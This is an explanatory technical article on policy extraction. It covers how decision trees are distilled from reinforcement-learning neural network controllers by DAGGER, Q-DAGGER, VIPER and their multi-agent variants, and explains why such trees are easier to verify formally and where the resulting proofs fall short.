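# Extracting decision trees from neural network policies so that they can be formally checked

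## What policy extraction is and why a tree is easier to check

Policy extraction copies the behaviour of a trained neural network into a simpler program, usually a decision tree, that another program can then analyse case by case. The networks are controllers that balance robots, advise aircraft or play games by choosing one action after another. They learn through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, and they can become very good at these tasks. But proving that a controller will never take a dangerous action is much easier for a decision tree than for a neural network, because a tree is just a nested list of yes-or-no tests.

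### Reinforcement learning on the cart-pole task

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one toy problem, cart-pole, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the cart rolls along a frictionless track. At every time step, the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling.

The *state* describes the system at one moment by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is one of the two pushes. A *policy*, written π, maps each state to an action. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, gives the remaining rules. Each of the four numbers in the state starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or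 the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps, or after 200 in an older version that work on verification still uses. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, so a policy that lasts all 200 steps in the older version earns a return of 200.

Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The value function V gives the return still to come if the policy carries on from a given state. The action-value function Q gives the return still to come if the controller takes some particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. In the notation of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, for a task of T steps,

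$$Q_t^{(\pi)}(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{t+1}^{(\pi)}(s'), \qquad V_t^{(\pi)}(s) = Q_t^{(\pi)}(s,\pi(s)),$$

where R(s) is the reward in state s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V is zero once step T arrives. Cart-pole involves no chance after the start, so the sum has a single term.

If a policy keeps the pole up from any state where that is still possible, then V is 50 at step 150 of 200, because 50 steps remain. When the pole is upright and nearly still, a push either way does no lasting harm, so Q is 50 for both actions. When the pole leans so far to the right that only a push to the right, which moves the cart back under it, can save it, Q is still 50 for that push but perhaps 2 for a push to the left. States like this, where a wrong action loses much of the future reward, are *critical states*. A copy of the policy that errs in them is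 a bad copy even if it is right nearly everywhere else.

### Decision trees and their regions

A decision tree starts with one test, usually a comparison of one variable with a threshold. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, and each leaf holds an action. Here is a small tree for a state of two numbers, a position x and a velocity v:

- if x is at most 3, go left;
- otherwise, if v is at most 1, go left;
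- otherwise, go right.

("Left" and "right" are the actions here, not branches of the tree.)

The tree can be drawn on a plane with x running across and velocity v running up. The first test draws a vertical line at x = 3, and the second draws a horizontal line at v = 1, but only to the right of the vertical one. This makes three regions. The action is *left* in the whole area left of the vertical line and in the lower right region, and *right* in the upper right region. Each of these is a **leaf region**, the set of all states that end in one leaf. Because every test involves a single variable, each region is a box, though some of its sides may lie at infinity. The regions cover every possible state and never overlap, and each test added to the tree adds exactly one region.

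The standard algorithm for growing such trees from labelled examples is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It tests every variable and every useful threshold, keeps the split that leaves the labels in the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, and repeats the procedure inside each group. Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group's labels are. It equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels, so it is zero when all the labels agree.

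Six examples are enough to grow the tree above. They combine x values of 1, 2 and 4 with v values of 0 and 2, and all are labelled "left" except (4, 2), which is labelled "right". The initial impurity is 1 − (25/36 + 1/36), or about 0.28. Splitting at x = 3 puts four "left" states on one side and one state of each label on the other, which lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.17. Splitting at v = 1 would give 0.22, and splitting at x = 1.5 would give 0.25. CART therefore splits at x = 3, then separates the remaining pair at v = 1 and stops. Because CART is greedy, taking the best split at each step and never revisiting it, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest tree that fits the data. This matters more here than in ordinary statistics because a larger tree means more cases to check.

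### Testing and proof

Testing a policy by running it many times can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one episode out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 test episodes will show no failures about 90 per cent of the time. More tests help, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that empirical validation cannot rule out such failures. They add a difficulty specific to control: a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can add up over a long run even if each decision looks sound by itself.

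Average return is no substitute either. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, examined cart-pole trees with near-maximal return and could prove none of them safe for 200 steps. For one tree the proof reached only 27 steps. (Their method errs on the side of caution, so a failed proof does not establish that the pole would really fall.)

*Formal verification* replaces the sample with a proof over all allowed states. It needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what must hold. König and colleagues write the safety requirement for a horizon of n steps as

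$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n: \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}},$$

which reads: from every start state in the set S₀, the state at every step up to n lies in the safe set. The start box of cart-pole contains infinitely many states, so no amount of running the policy can settle such a statement. A checker has to reason about whole sets at once. It ends, if it ends, with a proof or with a *counterexample*, a state or trajectory that violates the specification.

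In the example tree, the specification "whenever x is at least 5 and v is at least 2, the action is right" holds because the set of states meeting its conditions overlaps only the upper right region, where the action is right. Weakening the condition on x from 5 to 2 makes the set also overlap the region on the left of the sheet, where the action is left. Any state in that overlap, such as x = 2.5 and v = 2, is a counterexample. Checking a tree with L leaves requires comparing the set with at most L regions.

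Proving a claim about many steps takes more work. The checker also needs a mathematical model of how the cart moves, and the proof holds only for that model, so it doesn't cover a real cart with a sticky wheel. After each step, the set of possible states may straddle several leaf regions again and need further splitting, so the list of cases, which is short for one decision, can become very long over 200.

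### Why a ReLU network is harder

Most networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is active) or zero otherwise (the unit is inactive). For any fixed set of active units, the whole network is one linear formula. A ReLU network therefore also divides the state space into regions, with one linear formula in each, and a checker could in principle go through them one at a time, as it does with the leaves of a tree.

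A ReLU network with N hidden units has 2^N combinations of active and inactive units, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives as an upper bound on the number of linear regions. Adding a unit can double the number of combinations a checker has to consider, while adding a test to a tree adds only one region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. It reports that the naive method of splitting on every unit runs into this growth in practice. It also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

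The bound is a ceiling, and the architecture decides how close a network can come to it. For a single hidden layer with n₁ units and n₀ inputs, Montúfar and colleagues give the exact maximum as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_1}{j}.$$

With the four inputs of cart-pole and 64 units, that comes to 679,121 regions, far fewer than 2^64. Depth makes the growth exponential. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites a construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so 64 units are enough for more than a million teeth on a single input.

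But Hanin and Rolnick cite the sawtooth mainly to show that a little random noise on the weights destroys most of its teeth. They proved that in randomly initialised networks the number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and in their experiments on handwritten digits the number stayed close to that throughout training. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues found much the same for policies in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained 18 network configurations on four simulated locomotion tasks, and the density of regions along the agents' paths was roughly proportional to the number of units.

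So the exponential count is a worst case, and typical networks have far fewer regions. This weakens the argument for trees but doesn't remove it. Both studies counted regions along lines and trajectories, whereas a checker must cover a volume. Hanin and Rolnick guess that the full count is the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is nearly 17 million for 64 units and four inputs. The checker also has to find the regions in a network, while a tree already lists its regions.

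Some algorithms avoid much of the work. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the aircraft networks because many units turned out not to affect the property being checked. Newer tools go further, but Marzari and colleagues note that most examine one decision at a time and that the worst case is still exponential. Extracted trees can also be large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees of depth 15 have about 1,800 leaves per agent, which a computer can easily list but a person cannot practically read.

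### From network to verified tree

Engineers first train a network by reinforcement learning to serve as the *oracle*, the policy to copy. They run it, record the action it takes in each state it visits, and fit a tree to these state-action pairs. The multi-agent study just mentioned used 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes. The engineers then write down the specification and give it to a checker together with the tree and, for claims about more than one step, a model of the system. If the checker returns a proof, the tree is ready for use as far as that specification is concerned. If it returns a counterexample, somebody has to repair the tree, or decide that the specification was too strict, and run the check again.

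The value of the proof depends on which policy runs the system. A *replacement* tree takes over control from the network, so the proof applies directly to the policy in use, though the tree may perform worse than the network did. A *surrogate* tree is used only for study while the network stays in control, so the proof covers the network only if the two agree on every state that matters to the proof. The usual measure of agreement is *fidelity*, the share of states, drawn from some stated distribution, on which the tree and the network choose the same action. This is a much weaker condition. A fidelity of 99 per cent, measured on the states of 200-step episodes, still means an average of two different decisions per episode, and if even one falls in a critical state, the proof does not cover the network.

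A tree can also have a flaw that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong, and their checker found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball. The network did not have this flaw, but the researchers wrote that they had "no way of knowing" whether it had others. Because the check covered only the tree, a pass would not have shown that the network was free of flaws.

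The literature does not use "surrogate" and "replacement" consistently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) calls its shallow tree for balancing a pendulum a "surrogate", but reports that the tree performs as well as the network it copies, which is what one would want to know about a replacement.

### Where the idea came from

Policy extraction combines two older methods, model compression and imitation learning. In model compression, which Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2006 and which later work often calls distillation, a large model is trained first, and a smaller one is then trained on its outputs. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from demonstrations, originally those of a human expert. In policy extraction, a trained neural network provides the demonstrations and a decision tree learns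 from them. Bastani and colleagues combined the two methods in 2018 explicitly for verification. Earlier work on compressing models into trees mostly aimed for readability and dealt with classification more than control.

Bastani and colleagues trained a network first because, according to their slides for the paper, networks are easy to train but hard to verify, while trees are hard to train but easy to verify. On cart-pole, they compared extraction with fitted Q iteration, an existing method that trains a tree policy on reward without an oracle. Fitted Q iteration reached a return of 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes, while an extracted tree with a single test and two leaves reached the full 200. The comparison is now dated, because König and colleagues have since trained trees directly on reward, with no network policy to copy. In 2018, though, copying was the method that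 worked, and Bastani and colleagues' algorithm for it, VIPER, depends on giving the critical states extra weight.

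## How a tree learns from the network: DAGGER, Q-DAGGER and VIPER

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of extraction, trains the tree only once, on the oracle's own episodes. The tree can then agree with the oracle on nearly every recorded state and still fail to balance the pole.

The oracle's recorded episodes may include few of the states that the tree reaches when it is in control. A good cart-pole oracle might keep the pole within a degree of upright, so its episodes contain hardly any states in which the pole leans by five degrees. If the tree is in control and pushes the wrong way once, the pole can lean further than it ever did under the oracle, into states where the tree's thresholds rest on few or no examples. Another error is more likely there, and it makes the pole lean further still. Statisticians call a mismatch between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives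 in use *covariate shift*, and in control problems the copy's own mistakes produce it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Write π* for the oracle, π̂ for the copy and J for the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the oracle on a share ε of the states in the oracle's episodes, then

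$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound has one factor of T because the first error can come at any of T steps, and another because the copy may then stay in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost at every remaining step. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can reach 40, compared with 0.2 if each error affected only a single step. The extra cost is smaller on many tasks, but the bound is tight, because on some problems the cost grows with the square of the horizon.

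Collecting more of the same data doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues used a human player's demonstrations to train a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps of demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because most laps were alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the trained controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right beside one. These learners were not trees, but the problem comes from the data, so it affects trees too. For example, *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) reports that a tree trained only once may be a poor copy of the network it imitates, in this case a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning.

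### DAGGER: let the tree make its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAGGER, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. In the first round, the algorithm trains a copy on the states the oracle visits and the actions it takes there. From the second round on, the current copy controls the system, and the algorithm records the states it visits, including bad ones its mistakes lead to. The algorithm pairs each of these states with the action the oracle would have taken, adds the pairs to the data, and trains a new copy on everything collected so far. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the copy that does best in validation.

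So if the first cart-pole tree lets the pole lean by five degrees, the second tree trains on leaning poles and the pushes that would have kept them from falling. The loop needs an oracle that can label any state on demand. This would be hard for a human expert, who would have to label thousands of odd situations out of context, but a trained network can do it with little computation. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAGGER produced a controller for the kart game that never fell off the track.

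The guarantee for DAGGER contains a quantity u, and much of what follows turns on it. Imagine that the copy departs from the oracle's choice once, and that the oracle then takes over for the rest of the episode. The most that any such single departure can cost, in any state and at any time, is u. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

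where ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over all N rounds, and O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with T. If the oracle can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. But in cart-pole a single push can put the pole beyond saving. Then u is about as large as T, and the bound is back to T².

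### Q-DAGGER: charge each mistake what it costs

DAGGER counts every disagreement with the oracle as one error, whether it matters or not. The oracle can usually supply more information than that, because many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate Q. Bastani and colleagues used it to replace the count with a price. In their variant, Q-DAGGER, the loss of a policy π in state s at time t is

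$$\ell_t(s,\pi) = V_t^{(\pi^*)}(s) - Q_t^{(\pi^*)}(s,\pi(s)),$$

which is the return lost if π chooses one action in s and the oracle does the rest. The loss is zero wherever π and the oracle agree. In the leaning-pole state described earlier, where the right push is worth 50 and the wrong one 2, a mistake costs 48.

What makes this the right price is a short lemma. Let ℓ(π) be the average loss over the states that π itself visits, and let J now be the negative of the return. Then

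$$T\,\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^*).$$

The total loss along the tree's own episodes is therefore exactly the difference between the oracle's return and the tree's. Comparing two mixed policies shows why. The first follows the tree for t steps and the oracle afterwards, and the second follows the tree for t + 1 steps and the oracle afterwards. They differ in one decision, and using the tree for that decision lowers the return by V − Q in the state where it is made. Adding up these differences from t = 0 to t = T − 1 gives the total difference in return between a pure oracle and a pure tree.

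An algorithm can't easily minimise this loss directly, because the loss is generally not convex. (A convex function has a single valley, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a bad one.) Q-DAGGER therefore minimises an upper bound, which multiplies a convex penalty for disagreeing with the oracle by a weight

$$\tilde\ell_t(s) = V_t^{(\pi^*)}(s) - \min_{a} Q_t^{(\pi^*)}(s,a).$$

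The weight is the cost of the worst action available in s. It depends on the state and the oracle but not on the tree, so the algorithm can compute it before any training starts. With this loss, Bastani and colleagues obtain

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

with high probability after enough rounds, where the last term hides logarithmic factors.

The factor u disappears only because ε_N now averages errors weighted by how much a mistake matters in each state, instead of counting them. The new bound is still an improvement, because DAGGER's bound treats every mistake as if it were the worst possible in any state, while the new one weights each mistake according to the state where it occurs. For a policy that is right in the critical states but often wrong elsewhere, the new bound grows in proportion to T, while DAGGER's grows with T².

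### When the more faithful copy is the worse one

Bastani and colleagues built a small decision problem to show how much the two ways of counting can differ. The states lie in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. A state near the left end has a trapdoor, where the action "down" leads to the largest reward, T. An agent that walks past the trapdoor to the end of the row gets nothing. The right end gives a nearly equal reward of T − α, with α between 0 and 1. The oracle walks left and goes down through the trapdoor.

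Suppose the row has nine states on each side of the start, which makes T = 30 in the paper's construction, and α is 0.5. A policy that always goes left visits ten states and agrees with the oracle in all but the last, the trapdoor, but it earns 0. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the oracle in nine of its ten states and earns 29.5. Counting disagreements would therefore rate the policy that always goes left as by far the better copy of the oracle.

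The loss V − Q ranks the two policies correctly. A step to the right has zero loss at first, since the oracle could still turn round and reach the trapdoor in time. Only the last step, into the right-hand end, has a loss of 0.5. For "always left", every step has zero loss except the one past the trapdoor, which has a loss of 30. The totals, 0.5 and 30, equal the returns lost, as the lemma requires.

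Real tasks are rarely so contrived, but a mixture of many indifferent states and a few critical ones is common. Suppose that a dataset holds 100 states with two actions each:

| | Ordinary states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 95 | 5 |
| Q of the oracle's action | 10 | 10 |
| Q of the other action | 9.9 | 0 |
| Weight of each state | 0.1 | 10 |
| Weight of the whole group | 9.5 | 50 |
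| Share of the total weight | 16% | 84% |

A tree that is wrong only in the five critical states has a fidelity of 95 per cent and a total loss of 50. A tree that is wrong in 40 ordinary states has a fidelity of 60 per cent and a total loss of 4. An algorithm that maximises fidelity chooses the first tree. With Q-DAGGER's weights, the five critical states count for more than five times as much as the other 95 together, so the second tree scores much better.

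### VIPER step by step

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) adapts Q-DAGGER to decision trees. It takes the oracle, its Q-function, a number of rounds N and a number of episodes per round M, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and make the oracle the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes. Label every visited state with the oracle's action and add the pairs to the dataset.
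3. Compute the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a) of every state in the dataset, and draw a new training set from the dataset in which each pair appears with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Grow a tree on the new training set with CART, and make it the current policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N rounds are complete, then return the tree that scored best in validation.

For the game of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes.

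The third step is the only real difference from DAGGER. Drawing a weighted sample lets VIPER use CART unchanged, and on average it has the same effect as training on the weighted loss. In the 100-state example, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about 840 copies of the five critical states, so they would weigh heavily in CART's choice of tests. A state in which all actions are equally good has weight zero and is never sampled. CART therefore adds no tests to copy the oracle's arbitrary choices there, which is the main reason to expect smaller trees.

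Some oracles have no Q-function. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, and the result is a network that outputs, say, 99 per cent for left and 1 per cent for right. For these, VIPER sets

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(s,a),$$

where π*(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s. If V is the log-probability of the likelier action, a state with a 99–1 split gets a weight of about 4.6, and one with a 55–45 split gets about 0.2. The formula comes from a version of reinforcement learning called maximum-entropy, in which the policy makes an action exponentially more likely the more return it brings. An oracle trained in some other way may be very sure of itself where little is at stake, or undecided at the edge of a cliff, and then the weights point to the wrong states. The cart-pole tree with two leaves came from a policy-gradient oracle, so the substitution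 can work, though cart-pole is an easy test.

Later papers have made further substitutions while keeping the name VIPER. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) compares its own method with a "VIPER" baseline whose oracle was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. This oracle doesn't provide action values, so the baseline uses the margin between the network's scores for its two preferred actions as the weight. The paper describes this as an approximation, not a literal reproduction. A published score for VIPER may therefore be a score for DAGGER weighted by the network's confidence, which is little evidence of how well it works to weight states by how much the choice of action matters.

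### Where the theory stops

The theorem for Q-DAGGER does not cover VIPER. Like DAGGER's guarantee, it assumes a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, and a decision tree's loss isn't, since moving one threshold slightly can change the action for a whole block of states. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe training CART on the aggregated data as a heuristic. Even with a convex loss, the theorem would apply only to expected return, so safety would need a separate proof.

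The bound can also be weak when the tree is small. It compares the result with the best policy of the permitted kind, so ε_N is large if no small tree can imitate the oracle well. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compared VIPER with a solver that searches for the tree with the highest return and needs no oracle. Both were limited to trees with three levels of tests. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal policy scores 1, VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver 0.68 on a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes. On an artificial task designed to defeat greedy tree-growing, VIPER scored 0.34 and the solver 1.00. The solver did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks, but VIPER was clearly ahead on noughts and crosses (0.80 against 0.43). The solver also needs a complete model of the task and up to two hours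 to run.

On the ice grid, the oracle often crosses the right-hand side by a route too intricate for a tree with eight leaves. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves on that side anyway, though it rarely went there, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the side where it actually walked. This can happen even though most of the data in DAGGER's loop come from the trees' own episodes, because the dataset also keeps states from the oracle's episodes and from early, discarded trees. The same few leaves have to cover all of these states.

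The weights also depend on how accurately Q is estimated. A Q-network learns from the states that the oracle met in training, but DAGGER's loop is designed to collect states that a competent oracle avoids. The Q estimates and the oracle's choices of action are therefore likely to be least reliable in the states where they matter most for training the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend Q-DAGGER over DAGGER on theoretical grounds only when the Q-values are well estimated. When an oracle's training had not converged, the trees they extracted from it were poor and erratic.

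Finally, VIPER weights each state by the loss from taking the worst action, which may not be the mistake the tree makes. With two actions, only one mistake is possible, so the two losses are the same. But with three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, VIPER gives the state a weight of 10 even if the tree would only ever choose between the first two, where a mistake loses 0.1.

This happens in the left/right problem too. Choosing an unavailable action ends the episode, so choosing "down" in an ordinary state forfeits everything. Every state in which "always right" departs from the oracle therefore has the full weight of 30. That policy's nine disagreements add up to 270, while the single fatal error of "always left" adds up to 30. The theorem about the example concerns the exact loss V − Q, but Q-DAGGER minimises the weighted loss, which ranks the two policies wrongly, just as the plain count does.

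In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) removed this flaw by changing how the tree grows. Their algorithm, Dpic, scores each leaf by summing V(s) − Q(s, a) over its states, where a is the leaf's action, and chooses splits to reduce that sum. A near-miss then adds 0.1 and a disaster adds 10, even in the same state. They found that this criterion needs a larger tree than plain copying does to fit the same data, so for small trees they added a penalty for any disagreement with the oracle. Dpic can also work from the oracle's episodes alone. Li and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because the states that DAGGER's loop adds can shape the tree even if the oracle would never enter them.

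### Does the weighting make trees smaller?

The main evidence for the weights is a comparison on the Atari game Pong. Bastani and colleagues replaced the screen image with seven numbers for the positions and motions of the ball and the paddle. The return runs from −21, when the opponent wins every point, to 21. They grew trees of depths from 4 to 16 with VIPER and with unweighted DAGGER, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return. The counts include both tests and leaves:

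| Return reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At perfect play, a checker has to go through 385 leaf regions in VIPER's tree, compared with 3,984 in DAGGER's. The ratio varies from 4 to 27 across levels of play, so the paper's "order of magnitude" is a fair summary of only the two stronger levels. Bastani and colleagues thought VIPER's trees were probably smaller because of its emphasis on critical states.

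Kohler and colleagues later failed to find an advantage for Q-DAGGER. On the original Atari version of Pong, its trees performed about as well on average as DAGGER trees of the same size, which they write contradicts the earlier claim. But the two experiments differ in several ways. Kohler and colleagues' trees can compare two variables in one test, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. They also set the weight to the average Q-value minus the lowest. Perhaps most important, their Atari oracles were PPO networks, so they used log-probabilities in place of Q-values, while Bastani and colleagues used a network trained to predict Q-values. Kohler and colleagues list most of these differences as possible explanations.

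The two results are compatible if trees get smaller when states are weighted by how much the choice of action really matters, but not when they are weighted by the oracle's confidence. None of these papers tests this directly. The case for DAGGER's loop is stronger than that for VIPER's weights, but the loop doesn't keep trees small. The scheduling study, which used the loop without the weights, describes the resulting trees as "normally huge".

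For tasks with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, Kohler and colleagues' method uses no weights, which makes it plain DAGGER. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) applied the method to ten standard control tasks, limiting tree size to 1,024. The trees averaged 488 out of 500 on cart-pole and outscored their oracle on a lunar-landing task (233 against 149). They scored far below their oracle on two simulated walking robots, a running "half-cheetah" (5,023 against 8,898) and a two-legged walker (1,815 against 3,917). In 2018, Bastani and colleagues had come much closer to their oracle on the half-cheetah (4,014 against 4,189), but their oracle was weaker and their tree had 9,757 nodes.

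### MAVIPER: trees for several agents

Extraction becomes harder when several agents have to cooperate, each with its own tree. The direct extension is to run VIPER once for each agent while the networks control all the others. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, call this version IVIPER. Each tree then learns alongside excellent partners but is used alongside other trees that make mistakes, so the change of partners causes covariate shift again.

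MAVIPER trains the trees together, and it changes VIPER in three places. All the current trees act at once when the algorithm collects new episodes. The weight of a situation x for agent i becomes

$$\tilde\ell_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\!\left[\,Q_i(x,\pi_i^*(x),a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x,a_i,a_{-i})\right],$$

which is again the cost of the agent's worst action, but averaged over everything that the other agents (written −i) might do instead of assuming that they play like the oracle. The trees also grow in turns, one level at a time. Before it chooses a split for one agent, the algorithm predicts how every agent's finished tree will act on each training example, by fitting a provisional tree to the data available so far. It then discards the examples on which too few of the agents would act correctly, on the reasoning that one agent's right move gains little if its partners fail.

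MAVIPER's clearest gain over IVIPER came in a game in which two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. Milani and colleagues tested defenders with trees of depth 4 against a range of opponents. IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33 per cent of episodes, and MAVIPER's success rate was 44 percentage points higher. MAVIPER did better because the tests in each defender's tree mostly concerned a different target, whereas both of IVIPER's defenders concentrated on the real one, which left the other uncovered and showed the adversary which was real. Removing either the new weights or the prediction step made MAVIPER's defenders worse. In a predator-and-prey game, MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was significant in only two of the settings.

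Growing the trees jointly turned out to be slow and perhaps unnecessary. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which instead uses a single weight for the whole team, computed from the average of the agents' Q-functions. It draws one shared training set with that weight, then grows each tree separately. On a task in which three agents must spread out over three targets, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's score in 206 seconds instead of 21,189, though neither scored as well as the networks. On simulated traffic lights in Cologne and Ingolstadt, MAVIPER left longer queues than IVIPER. HYDRAVIPER left the shortest queues of the three, and they were shorter on average than those left by the networks its trees had copied.

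HYDRAVIPER has its own scaling problem, because its weight depends on the team's worst *joint* action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For the seven junctions in Ingolstadt, Chen and colleagues split the agents into two groups of neighbours. This reduced the largest set of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 and cut the running time by a fifth without reducing performance.

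## What the extracted program reads and what form it takes

The quantities the extracted program reads and the tests and actions it may contain are chosen before training, and these choices limit what a proof about the program can cover.

### Named quantities instead of pixels

Most extracted trees read a short list of named quantities instead of raw pixels, because the brightness of a single pixel is almost useless to a controller. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network reads screen images, but their tree reads the positions and motions of the ball and the paddle, which a separate step computes from the images.

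The finished system therefore has two parts. An extractor g turns an image o into a list of numbers g(o), and the tree T turns those numbers into an action T(g(o)). A proof about T doesn't cover g. Suppose a checker has proved that the tree moves the paddle up whenever the numbers place the ball above it. If the extractor's value for the ball's position is too low, the paddle can still move the wrong way, even though the proof is correct and the tree's action is right for the numbers it received.

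Extending the proof to the whole system also requires showing that the extractor's readings are never off by more than some amount δ, and that the tree still meets the specification when its inputs are off by up to δ. A checker can handle the claim about the tree, because it is about sets of states. The claim about the extractor is much harder to prove because it concerns images. If the extractor is itself a neural network, proving the claim requires verifying a neural network, which policy extraction was meant to avoid.

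Bastani and colleagues consider the limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems. They add that most verification tasks need a model of how the system moves, which already describes positions and velocities. This is a good reason to state the proof in those terms, but it doesn't make the measurements accurate. The gap between the proof and the deployed system is also wider when the tree is a surrogate for the network than when it replaces it, because many different images can give the same list of numbers. The network may act differently on each of those images, while the tree takes the same action for all of them.

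Kohler and colleagues avoided the perception step on Atari games by reading the positions of objects from the console's memory. Their scores therefore show how well a tree can play when it doesn't have to find the objects in an image. The tree can still use only the inputs it is given. In the submarine game Seaquest, a tree that isn't given the oxygen level can't learn to surface in time. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background, although a player needs to know where the walls are to find a way through.

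Better inputs can matter more than a better learning algorithm. In the multi-agent study mentioned earlier, hand-designed features raised fidelity from 78.2 to 97.9 per cent. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* tested the effect on DoorKey, a puzzle in which an agent on a square grid fetches a key, opens a locked door and walks to a goal. The study trained 15 networks on an 8-by-8 grid and extracted several copies from each. Some trees read absolute coordinates, with tests such as "is the agent's column at least 5?". Others read relations, such as whether the agent is facing the key. All the copies then played on other grid sizes without retraining, as did a list of rules in the programming language Prolog that used the same relations. The returns are averages over the middle half of the 15 runs:

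| Policy | Median size | Return on 6×6 | Return on 8×8 | Return on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| CART, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Prolog rules, relations | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |

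When the inputs are the same, it makes little difference whether the copy is a tree or a list of rules. But the relations contain much of the solution. One of them searches for the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal and returns the next move. A proof about a 14-leaf tree that uses this search has to assume that the search is correct, just as a proof about the Pong tree assumes that the readings of the ball are correct.

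### Linear leaves and slanted splits

The trees VIPER usually extracts test one variable at each node and assign a fixed action to each leaf. This divides the states into boxes, so a checker can find overlaps by comparing intervals. With enough leaves, such a tree can approximate almost any policy, but it has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of boxes. When the action is a number, such as a force, the tree can output no more distinct values than it has leaves.

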